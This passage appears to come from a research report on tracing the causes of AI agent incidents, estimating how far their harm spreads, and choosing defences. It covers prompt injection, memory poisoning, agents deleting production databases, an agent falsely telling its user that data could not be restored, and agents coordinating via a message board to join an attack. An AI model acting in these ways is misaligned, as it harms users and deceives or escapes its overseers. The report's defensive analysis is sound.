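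Together, the five models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database. They deleted no rows in the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database can lead an agent to delete live records during routine work. It also supports classing the incident as a mistaken action, because the harm occurs in the rebuild without any injected instruction or planted value.

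The average combines very different results from different models. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in its 6 main sessions or in 60 repeats. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither did any harm in three sessions. The Stack reported that Lemkin's agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were not among the five models.

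The rebuild may also differ from the original in how the deletion happened. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent said that it had panicked on seeing an empty database and had assumed that a "push" would be safe. The agent's own account is weak evidence, but it does not mention running tests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) gives the rebuild some support, reporting that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. The Stack noted that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so the experiment cannot establish why the original agent acted.

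It also leaves out a second error. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent and given up, the permanent loss would have been a corrupted-output error in addition to the mistaken action. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. An analyst could test that explanation with a separate pair of rebuilds, one with the documentation and one without.

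### How many runs are enough

In a hypothetical example, an analyst prepares two copies of the firm's mailbox, one containing the hostile email and the other containing neutral text in its place, and runs the invoice assistant 15 times on each. The assistant forwards the invoices in 7 runs with the hostile email and in none with the neutral text. The estimated effect of the hostile email is 7/15 − 0/15, or about 47 percentage points.

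A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the email made no difference. In that case, the 7 harmful runs could have fallen anywhere among the 30, and the chance that all of them fell in the group with the email is

*p* = C(15, 7) / C(30, 7) = 6,435 / 2,035,800 ≈ 0.003

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The analyst can be fairly confident that the instruction caused the forwarding, and the incident is a control-hijacking error. If the assistant had instead forwarded the invoices in 7 runs with the email and 6 without, *p* would be 0.5. The analyst would then have to look for another cause, even with an injection in the log.

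The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. At 95 percent confidence, 7 harmful runs out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 25 and 70 percent. Nor do 15 clean runs mean that the true rate is zero. For *n* runs without harm, the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

This comes to about 20 percent for 15 runs, 11 percent for 30 and 6 percent for 60. An assistant that wrongly forwarded invoices in 10 percent of ordinary weeks would still complete 15 control runs without a mistake about one time in five.

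Very small tests can establish almost nothing. If an agent does harm in all three runs with the hazard and in none of three without it, *p* is 0.05, which just misses the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. Wang and colleagues ran each model three times per condition and pooled the five models, giving 15 sessions for a typical rebuild. The pooled upper limit of 20 percent on the harm rate applies to the five models combined. For a single model with no harm in three sessions, the limit is 56 percent.

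An analyst who tests many incidents also has to account for chance results. Wang and colleagues adjust their *p*-values for the number of tests and call a replication "supported" only if the adjusted value is below 0.05. If the hazard led to some harm but the adjusted value is 0.05 or higher, the replication is "suggestive". If no session with the hazard caused harm, it is "not reproduced".

### Results of the 108 replications

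The project produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication cost about $3.28, including runs on all five models. The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm. In the last two rows, the hazard was text from a source such as an email, or a malicious or altered tool.

| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
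|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the hazard | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| All, controls | 106 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| No attacker, with the hazard | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Untrusted instructions, with the hazard | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Untrusted components, with the hazard | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |

The low rates in the controls mean that the hazards, not the tasks themselves, account for nearly all the harm. For every model, replications without an attacker did more harm than those with untrusted instructions, though the gap for DeepSeek was only one point. If a log contains both a hostile email and an ordinary trap such as a shared database, the analyst therefore has no reason to suspect the email first.

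Results for one incident do not reliably predict results for another. Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2 percent. In 18 replications every model did harm at least once, and in 51 no model did. In the remaining 39, including the Replit deletion, only some of the models did.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89 percent of the replications, but this figure includes harm reproduced only in follow-up attempts. The five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 percent. Of these, 32 were supported, 23 were suggestive and 2 had no control. The researchers then retried the 51 failed replications and reproduced the harm in 39. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these without any change to the rebuild. The other 16 worked only in later rounds, for example after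 the researchers allowed more turns or restored a product detail missing from the report. The 89 percent figure is a fair measure of how many reported mistakes some model can make, but it overstates how many the five models still made.

### Editing one step

Comparing whole sessions can identify the cause of a type of incident, but sessions in the same rebuild may go wrong for different reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the first harmful step in each of 208 sessions. They had the same model regenerate that step five times in the original context and five times after each of several edits to the context. One edit removed the task's request for the step, another removed third-party text, and others added a warning or repeated a rule.

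An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, the 95 percent intervals for that rate before and after the edit did not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length did not have the same effect. With five choices before the edit and five after, only a drop from five harmful choices to none meets the interval requirement. This strict test probably misses some real causes.

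At least one edit worked in 118 of the 208 sessions, and more than one worked in 62 of those. The most common cause was the task itself. Removing its request for the step or its pressure on the agent worked in 63 sessions. In 53, a warning about the hazard worked whether it came early or late, which suggests the agent had not recognized the danger. In another 42 sessions, the agent repeated the harm at least four times out of five and no edit stopped it.

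Removing an attacker's text worked in 13 sessions, while removing a third party's innocent text worked in 21 sessions that had no attacker. An analyst who looks only for malicious text will therefore miss some of what influences an agent's actions.

Some of those 21 sessions may not be control-hijacking errors, because removing a text removed its facts along with any instructions. If an agent deleted the wrong folder because a colleague's note gave the wrong name, removing the note would prevent the harm, but the error would be value substitution. An analyst can tell the two errors apart by rewriting the text so that it keeps its facts but no longer directs the agent, as AttriGuard does. If the harm still occurs, the facts probably caused it.

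The count of 13 may also be too low, for the reason Shah gives. Suppose the invoice assistant reads the hostile email, writes down a plan to forward the invoices, and sends them three steps later. If the analyst removes the email just before the send step, the plan is still in the context and the assistant may follow it anyway. It would be safer to go back to when the email arrived, replace the instruction, and let the assistant continue from there.

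Such a rerun needs a control, because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop to test how well models diagnose failed runs. They restore the shop to its state before a chosen step, substitute a different action and let the same agent continue, repeating this five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, then subtract its success rate from that of the substitute. Before the main test, they discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because the outcomes varied too much on replay. They caution that an action that rescues a failed run may not come at the point where the trouble began.

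### When a replay fails or misleads

Twelve of the ROGUE-AI replications did not reproduce the harm on any model. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and their reports described the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool replies before it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. One of these was EchoLeak, where Claude Haiku 4.5 called the injected request an attack and refused. Aim Labs had demonstrated EchoLeak on Microsoft's actual product, so a failed replay does not prove that a report is false.

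The choice of model can also give false reassurance. When the researchers reran eight of the injection exploits after further work on the rebuilds, five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, while between zero and four worked on each of the five main models. An analyst who replays an incident on a newer model may therefore wrongly conclude that a text did not hijack the original agent.

Simulated tools and a shared test program may also change an agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues checked this by running ten of the destructive replications in Codex and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions in the test program. The similar rates are reassuring for deletions, but the comparison did not include email or payments.

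A more serious weakness is that two builders can reach different results from the same report. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications, which other models had written. Harm occurred at almost the same overall rate, in 11 of 30 new sessions and 11 of 33 old ones, but only 6 of the 11 pairs agreed on whether the incident recurred. Also, in seven replications that reproduced the harm, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, and five of those seven were rated "supported". The project's averages are therefore more reliable than its verdict on any one incident.

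The project offers little evidence about corrupted-output errors, because it covers only harm that an agent caused through a tool. Only four replications involved invented facts, and their rate of harm ranged from 0 to 20 percent, depending on the model. An analyst could still apply the same method to the misread invoice by running the assistant repeatedly on the original document and on a copy with a clearer decimal point. The layout would be the likely cause if the error occurred only with the original, but if it occurred equally often with both, the analyst would have to look for another cause.

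A firm investigating its own agent has an advantage over outside researchers because it may have the full log and access to the same model, but it still has to confirm that it has restored the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. An analyst should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original log before changing anything. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, an exact match may be impossible, and the analyst will have to rely on repeated runs with and without the suspected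 cause.

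## Estimating how far the harm can spread

A replay can show what caused the harm in one session, but a firm also needs to know what else the same failure has damaged, or could damage before someone stops it. Engineers call the extent of this damage the **blast radius**. It depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do if the agent was hijacked, and on how many people or systems rely on the output if the output was corrupted.

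### What limits each kind of harm

A hijacked agent can misuse any tool it has, so its permissions set the outer limit. Within that limit, the damage grows until someone stops the agent:

*H* = min(*V*, *s* × *t*)

Here *V* is the most damage the agent's permissions allow, *s* is the damage it does per hour, and *t* is the number of hours before someone stops it. An assistant that can forward a whole mailbox in a few minutes reaches *V* almost at once, so a quick response prevents little of the damage. If an agent can pay out only €500 a day, stopping it on the first day saves most of the money.

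The same formula applies to a mistaken action, because the agent uses the same permissions. But an attacker will look for the most valuable thing within reach, while a mistaken agent damages whatever its task happens to involve.

The agent's permissions do not limit a corrupted output, because the people who rely on it act with permissions of their own. An assistant that can only read invoices can still cause an overpayment if its user has access to the bank account. The number of people or systems that come to harm is roughly

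*E* = *n* × *w* × *a*

where *n* is the number that receive an answer on the subject, *w* is the share of those answers that are wrong, and *a* is the share of recipients who believe a wrong answer and act on it. Multiplying *E* by the average loss gives the cost.

### A support bot and a mailbox

In an invented example, a support bot has 50,000 conversations a month, and 2 percent of them touch on the refund policy. The bot gets the policy wrong in 30 percent of those answers, and 10 percent of the customers who receive a wrong answer act on it. The monthly harm is

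50,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 30 people

Staff could use the firm's logs to count the conversations that mentioned refunds, then check a sample of the answers to estimate how many were wrong. The share of customers who acted on a wrong answer is harder to find, because they may not tell the firm. If that share were 40 percent instead of 10, the estimate would rise to 120 people.

Now suppose the firm also has an assistant with access to a mailbox containing messages from 6,000 customers. One hijacked session could expose all of those customers' messages at once. At 30 people a month, the support bot would take more than 16 years to affect that many.

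But the hijack may never happen, while the wrong answers go out every month. If each of the 30 customers loses €200, the bot does €6,000 of damage a month. If a mailbox leak would cost €300,000 and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any month, its average cost is €3,000 a month. The bot is more expensive on average, but a firm that could not survive a €300,000 loss should still deal with the mailbox first.

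### An invented package name

Some corrupted outputs reach far more people than a single mailbox leak would. Record AIR-2024-0014 in Kumar and colleagues' registry describes a research demonstration in which people acted on a model's output. According to the registry, this led to more than 30,000 authentic downloads and use in company repositories.

In March 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, a language-model security company, disclosed a case that matches that description. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado tested how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Developers install packages by typing a short command with the package's name, so an attacker who registers a name the model invented can send malicious code to anyone who follows the model's advice.

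Lanyado asked four models 47,803 "how to" programming questions. Depending on the model, between 22 and 65 percent of the answers involved an invented package. An attacker also needs names that recur, so Lanyado chose 20 questions that had produced invented packages and asked each one 100 times per model. The invented packages recurred at rates of about 14 to 24 percent.

One recurring name was "huggingface-cli". The real tool exists, but developers install it under a different name. Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name, and a second package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months the first package had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. The installation instructions for an Alibaba research project also included a step to install it.

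The figure is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower count, more than 15,000, and says the cause of the downloads is unclear. The nonsense package could help identify downloads by scanners, but not one company's build system downloading the same package every night. Some people may also have copied the command from instructions like Alibaba's without asking a model. Those downloads would still count toward the blast radius if a model wrote the instructions, but a count based only on the model's conversations would miss them.

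When a developer types the command, the incident is a corrupted-output error, because a person relied on a wrong name. Kumar and colleagues code the harm as realized, but the package was empty and could hardly have hurt anyone who installed it. If realized harm requires an actual loss, the case is closer to a demonstrated attack on an unusually large scale. A criminal who had registered the name first could have run code on every machine that installed the package, with whatever permissions each installation had. An invented name would then have led to thousands of separate break-ins without anyone hijacking the model.

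### The DataTalks.Club deletion

An agent's mistake can also do as much damage as many deliberate attacks. In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the blog alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a list of the systems it manages, called a state file. Four steps led to the deletion:

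1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed and began creating duplicates of systems that were already running.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
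4. The agent then decided that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not intervene. The command deleted everything on the old list.

The loss included the database, the network and two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table held 1,943,200 rows.

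Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists it as an AI incident and attributes it to overreliance on the agent and insufficient safeguards. No one attacked the site, and the old state file was Grigorev's own, so this was a mistaken action. Wang and colleagues label its cause "wrong target".

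An earlier decision had increased how far the harm could spread. The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the new website's systems separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With separate systems and separate state files, a mistake in the new project would have been much less likely to affect the courses.

An attacker in control of the agent in this case could have run the same command, and could have copied the students' data first. For any one agent, then, the worst possible hijack is at least as bad as the worst possible mistake. But an actual mistake by an agent with broad permissions can do far more damage than an actual hijack of one that can only read a calendar. The worst cases of hijacks and corrupted outputs can't be ranked in the same way, because different people's permissions limit the harm from each.

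### Persistence through memory

Closing a hijacked session may not end the hijack if the agent has a memory. Many agents save notes about a user's preferences and past tasks, then retrieve them in later sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, the instruction can hijack those sessions too, without a new attack.

In March 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *From Storage to Steering*, using agents built on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They selected 36 tools from each of two popular collections, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and made a safe and a risky version of each. The agents' instructions favoured the safe version. An attacker with no special access then used ordinary conversation to get a rule into the agent's memory, such as always using a certain tool first.

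The researchers next cleared the conversation, leaving only the memory, and gave the agent a harmless task. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the risky tool. As controls, they ran the same tasks with no added memory and with a harmless memory.

The malicious memory clearly caused the agents to choose the risky tool. They chose it in 97.2 to 100 percent of trials with the memory, depending on the model and tool collection, and never in either control. With 36 trials per setting, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent, but pooling the six combinations of model and collection lowers that limit to about 2 percent.

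Changing the order of steps was harder. A malicious memory made agents violate a required order, such as an audit before a transfer, in 53 to 69 percent of trials. The override of tool choice carried over to unrelated tasks and lasted through tests of more than 30 rounds.

Whenever a later task retrieved the malicious note, the agent returned to the risky tool, even after being corrected in conversation. Clearly describing the tool as harmful did not prevent this either. In the hijack formula, *t* therefore runs until someone removes the note, even if the user has noticed the problem and told the agent to stop.

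The study's default setup made the attack easier because it told agents to put stored preferences ahead of their general guidelines. Removing that instruction lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, to 94 percent for GPT-5 mini and Claude. When a summary of each conversation was saved instead of the original text, the malicious rule survived in only 61 to 64 percent of cases, but every rule that survived still worked. Keeping system rules apart from user preferences, and telling the agent that the rules come first, produced attack success rates from 3 to 100 percent.

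The experiment measured which tools the agents chose but not any resulting damage. The damage a persistent hijack can do depends on what the chosen tool can access.

Corrupted-output errors can also persist in memory. If the invoice assistant misreads a supplier's usual price and saves the wrong figure, every later answer that uses it may be wrong. An analyst who finds either kind of error should therefore search the agent's memory for it and identify every session that retrieved it.

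### Spread between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. OWASP's March 2026 scoring guide for agent risks describes a hypothetical logistics network in which an attacker compromises an agent that reports stock at one warehouse. The agent reports that an essential part is running out when the shelves are full. A central planning agent accepts the report and orders other warehouses to send their stock, which creates real shortages elsewhere.

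The attacker controlled only the reporting agent, which had no authority to move anything. An analyst who looked only at that agent's permissions would badly underestimate the damage, so the estimate has to include every agent that accepts its reports and what those agents can do. In the formula for corrupted output, the share of recipients that act may also be close to 100 percent, because a program designed to trust its peers acts on their reports without checking them.

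Harmful behaviour can also spread between agents without an attacker. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in test environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to Wang and colleagues, one agent with an impossible task opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

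Wang and colleagues recreated the start of this process with 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half could not finish their task because a decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration mentioned a message board, and there was no rule against using it. All 35 agents without a key read the board and 11 posted requests, the first within about a minute. When the line mentioned a read-only site instead, none posted. In a larger run that banned messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway, although that run also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the original report.

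No agent shared keys in the recreation, because none of the agents that held them opened the board. The recreation therefore supports the account of how the agents began to coordinate, but provides no evidence about how easily they could go on to attack another company.

### Reversibility and time to discovery

Two incidents with the same reach can cause very different lasting losses. A firm can restore deleted files if it has a working backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but once a stranger has read a leaked document, the disclosure can't be undone. Grigorev's site lost everything one evening and had its data back by the next.

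Hijacks may be more worrying partly because the harm they cause is harder to reverse. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes 76 prompt injections against shipped products, 44 of which disclosed data. Among the 72 incidents that caused harm in practice, most of which involved no attacker, data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases, while 10 disclosed data. However, researchers chose what to demonstrate, so real attackers may cause a different mix of harm. The Agent Incident Registry cannot be used to check this, because Kumar and colleagues found too little information in their sources to analyse reversibility or financial loss.

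Corrupted outputs usually take longer to discover. Grigorev learned of the deletion when the course platform went down that night, but a wrong refund policy causes no outage. If the support bot's firm discovers the error after six months, about 180 people will have been harmed instead of 30. An invented package name can become harder to spot, because a developer who checks whether the package exists will find it once someone has registered the name.

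A delay in discovering a leak matters less if the leak is already complete. If an attacker copies the whole mailbox in the first hour, the same amount is exposed whether the theft is discovered the next day or the next month. A longer delay does give the attacker more time to use the data and, if the hijack persists, to collect new messages as they arrive.

### Severity scores

Analysts often rate the severity of a flaw with a single number. The best-known scale is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP's AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score for the features of an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the harm that agents do during ordinary tasks.

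| Score | What it rates | What raises the severity | Class it handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | A flaw in a system | Easier attacks and greater damage to systems | Corrupted output |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an agent | A higher CVSS score, and features such as autonomy, tools and memory | Mistaken action |
| Rabanser and colleagues' harm scale | Broken rules in ordinary tasks | More frequent or more serious violations | Control hijacking |

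CVSS suits control hijacking fairly well. Sophos, a security company, lists its six impact measures, which cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of other systems the attack reaches. An analyst can use the three measures for other systems to score harm to the mailboxes and databases connected to a hijacked agent. But none of the six covers people who believed a false answer. The misread invoice total damaged no system, so it would score close to zero however much the user overpaid.

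CVSS scores also do not account for reversibility. Version 4.0 added an optional "Recovery" measure, as Vumetric's *New CVSS 4.0 vulnerability severity rating standard released* (2023) reports, but FIRST specifies that such supplemental measures do not change the score.

AIVSS starts with the CVSS score *C* and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

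*F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. The analyst rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* ranges from 0.5 for a flaw with no known exploit to 1 for one that attackers already use. *M* is 1 if the firm has no effective protections and falls to 0.67 if it has strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal through conversation until it gives inaccurate results. CVSS rates this at 2.1, which is low. With *F* at 6.5, *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the AIVSS score is

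2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1

which is high. AIVSS therefore takes corrupted output more seriously than CVSS does, but the result is sensitive to the analyst's judgment. If the assistant remembered only the current session, *F* would drop by half a point and the score would fall to 6.7, which is medium. The size of the audience, on the other hand, has no place in the formula, so the score would be the same for 30 misled customers as for 30,000.

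AIVSS does little to distinguish between hijacks at the upper end of its scale. Seven of OWASP's ten examples score as critical, and OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent.

Mistaken actions fit this scoring method worst because both inputs require a flaw that someone could exploit. To score the DataTalks.Club deletion, an analyst would have to describe an attack that never happened. No exploit existed, so *T* would be 0.5 by OWASP's definition, which would halve the agent's contribution to the score even though the database was deleted. But OWASP's example of a logging fault with no attacker uses the default value of 0.97, so two analysts could reasonably choose different values.

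Rabanser and colleagues do not need an attacker or a software flaw. They had a language model review agents' work for broken rules, such as an unauthorized change to a booking or an incorrect refund, and rate each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Their safety score is

*S* = 1 − *P*(violation) × average severity of a violation

This works for an assistant that pays the wrong supplier. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in the researchers' customer service test. But they deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so an agent could score perfectly and still forward a mailbox to a stranger who asked for it.

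The average can also hide rare disasters. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average for a similar reason, but their safety score still combines frequency and severity. Its highest severity rating also covers everything from one serious error to the loss of a whole database. An analyst who reports any of these scores should therefore include the underlying estimates of what the agent could reach, how many people relied on its output, and how long the failure lasted.

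## Choosing fixes that match the cause

A severity estimate helps a firm decide how urgently to act, but the right repair depends on the cause and on how much ordinary work the firm can tolerate losing.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking, which researchers usually call information-flow control, can stop a hijack without recognizing the hostile text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version called FIDES, built at Microsoft. The basic method has four steps:

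1. Code around each tool labels the data that the tool returns. One part of the label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
2. The labels spread. Whatever the model writes next inherits the labels of everything in its context, since nobody can tell which parts influenced it. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.
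3. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares its labels with a rule for that tool. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted context. Data may go only to people on its list of readers.
4. A call that breaks the rule does not run, and the agent receives a message about the violation.

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. In the forwarding case, the stranger's email would make the assistant's context untrusted, and the stranger would not be allowed to read the suppliers' invoices. The send call would break both rules, however innocent the attacker's request sounded.

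This basic version also blocks many legitimate tasks. Once the assistant has read one outside email, it can no longer pay anyone. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. The model sees a placeholder for each email and can pass it to a tool without reading the email. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools reads it, and FIDES puts the answer behind another placeholder with the same label. The main model can request a summary of three emails and send it to a colleague without seeing any instructions hidden in them.

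Costa and colleagues tested these designs with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows how many injections achieved the attacker's goal, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The other columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
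| Labels and blocking only | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

With its blocking rules switched off, FIDES relied on placeholders alone and let 21 injections through, because the main model could still open a placeholder and read the text.

A better model recovers some of the lost work. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over plain labelling grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Other losses are deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid when the file comes from outside.

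The perfect security score depends on correct labels. The researchers marked every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, but a firm doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. The benchmark has also become easier. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested two designs related to FIDES and found that every model resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement, so zero successful attacks on that benchmark no longer shows that the rules blocked the attacks.

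### Why limiting tools does not stop value substitution

A simpler defence is **least privilege**, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with Tool Filter, which has the model discard unnecessary tools before it starts a task. Tool Filter cut successful injections from 152 to 20. An assistant that only lists invoices would lose its send tool, so the forwarding could not happen.

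When an attacker swaps the account number in a payment, the defence has to check the account number itself. Removing tools doesn't help, because the assistant needs the payment tool to pay the invoice as the user asked, and the attacker's number goes through that same tool. Fixing the order of steps in advance doesn't help either, because the order is already correct.

FIDES can enforce a rule that, for example, requires a trusted recipient for a message but allows untrusted text in its body. However, the rules that Costa and colleagues used in their tests did not check the arguments of tool calls, so their result is poor evidence about swapped account numbers.

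SPA, the system Girrens and Wang built, checks every value. Its planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs and never receives a tool's output. Code then traces each value's trust label through the plan and rejects the plan if any input is less trusted than the receiving tool requires. A summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, so an attacker cannot make a value look reliable by having a model rewrite it. SPA also stores the label with any result it saves, so an account number taken from an untrusted email on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

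Girrens and Wang ran 949 attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. With the fixed plan alone, four attacks (0.4 percent) succeeded, and adding the label checks stopped those four. The checks also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent, mainly because they rejected plans that used outside data in sensitive actions.

Under such a rule, the assistant could not pay even an honest invoice, because the amount comes from a supplier. A finer rule could require the account number to come from the firm's own supplier file but let the amount come from the invoice. This would stop a swapped account number but not an inflated amount. Girrens and Wang propose requirements for individual values as future work.

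Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a system by Kim and colleagues, leaves the decision to the user. It also divides the agent in two. The part that reads untrusted text holds an access token with few permissions, and the part with full permissions receives only placeholders. When an untrusted value is about to enter a privileged action, PFI pauses and shows the user the value, its source and the action. It also alerts the user when the agent tries to follow untrusted text as instructions, as with the fake installation guide.

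The PFI researchers' test is the most relevant to value substitution because they tested attacks that plant false data, such as phishing links, as well as AgentDojo's injected instructions. The false-data attacks compromised 34 to 53 percent of tasks on an undefended agent, depending on the model. With PFI, neither type of attack succeeded. However, the researchers counted every alert as a stopped attack, so the result assumes that the user reads each alert and refuses the action.

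The PFI evaluation also included f-secure, an earlier design that hides untrusted text from the planner but does not check which actions use that text. It completed 40 percent of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 62 percent for PFI. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, while an agent that asked before every tool call would have raised 4.1. With PFI, the average task took 8.9 seconds instead of 5.5.

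### An origin label does not show whether content is true

An origin label records where content came from, not whether it is accurate. When the assistant misreads €1,480 as €14,800, the wrong figure carries the same label as the right one would have. A supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account is labelled untrusted even though it is correct, while an outdated account number in the firm's own files is still labelled trusted.

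One AgentDojo task shows how an agent can follow every rule and still act on weak evidence. The user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions, and the model never opened them. It saw a transaction for a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password. The context was still trusted, so the rules allowed the change, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

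Tracking can still stop some mistakes, because its rules apply to a tool call regardless of what caused it. *APPA* (2026), another design for tracking data in agents, treats hallucination and bad reasoning, like injection, as possible sources of an improper tool call. But tracking can only stop mistakes that break a rule. If the assistant pays Alder Paint instead of Alder Print, and both account numbers come from the firm's own file, the labels are correct and tracking allows the payment.

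Someone can also change a label by vouching for the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added this option to Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning. Suppose an outside email lists ten jobs, each requiring a sensitive action. The user can approve each action separately or endorse the email once, after which the agent treats it as trusted. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of times a person had to step in by a factor of up to 1.9. But if the user endorses the email without reading it closely and the seventh job contains a false account number, the agent will trust that number too.

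Without such endorsements, restrictive labels accumulate. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents whose tools sometimes introduced a sensitive label that nothing could remove. Letting agents pass results directly to one another slowed the label's spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation contained no language model, and it measured how many tool calls the label reached, not how many tasks failed.

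### Correcting wrong content

Labels cannot detect a wrong answer, so corrupted output needs a check on its content. One option is grounding, or tying each statement to a passage in a source. The invoice assistant could return each total with the exact text it came from, and ordinary code could confirm that the text appears in the invoice and that the digits match. This would catch €14,800 if the invoice reads "1,480.00". A customer service bot like Cursor's could answer policy questions only when it can quote a published policy, which it couldn't do for an invented rule.

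Grounding fails if the source is wrong or the assistant quotes the wrong passage. An assistant that mistakes a deposit for the total can still quote the deposit accurately. The false news summary would also pass, because the article contained the false statement. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in FIDES, where an email could still cause the isolated second model to return an empty summary. Access to sources also doesn't guarantee good judgment about them, as the citation checkers in HALLMARK showed.

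An assistant can also abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if someone relies on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of having a person handle the case. Abstaining is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > *C*

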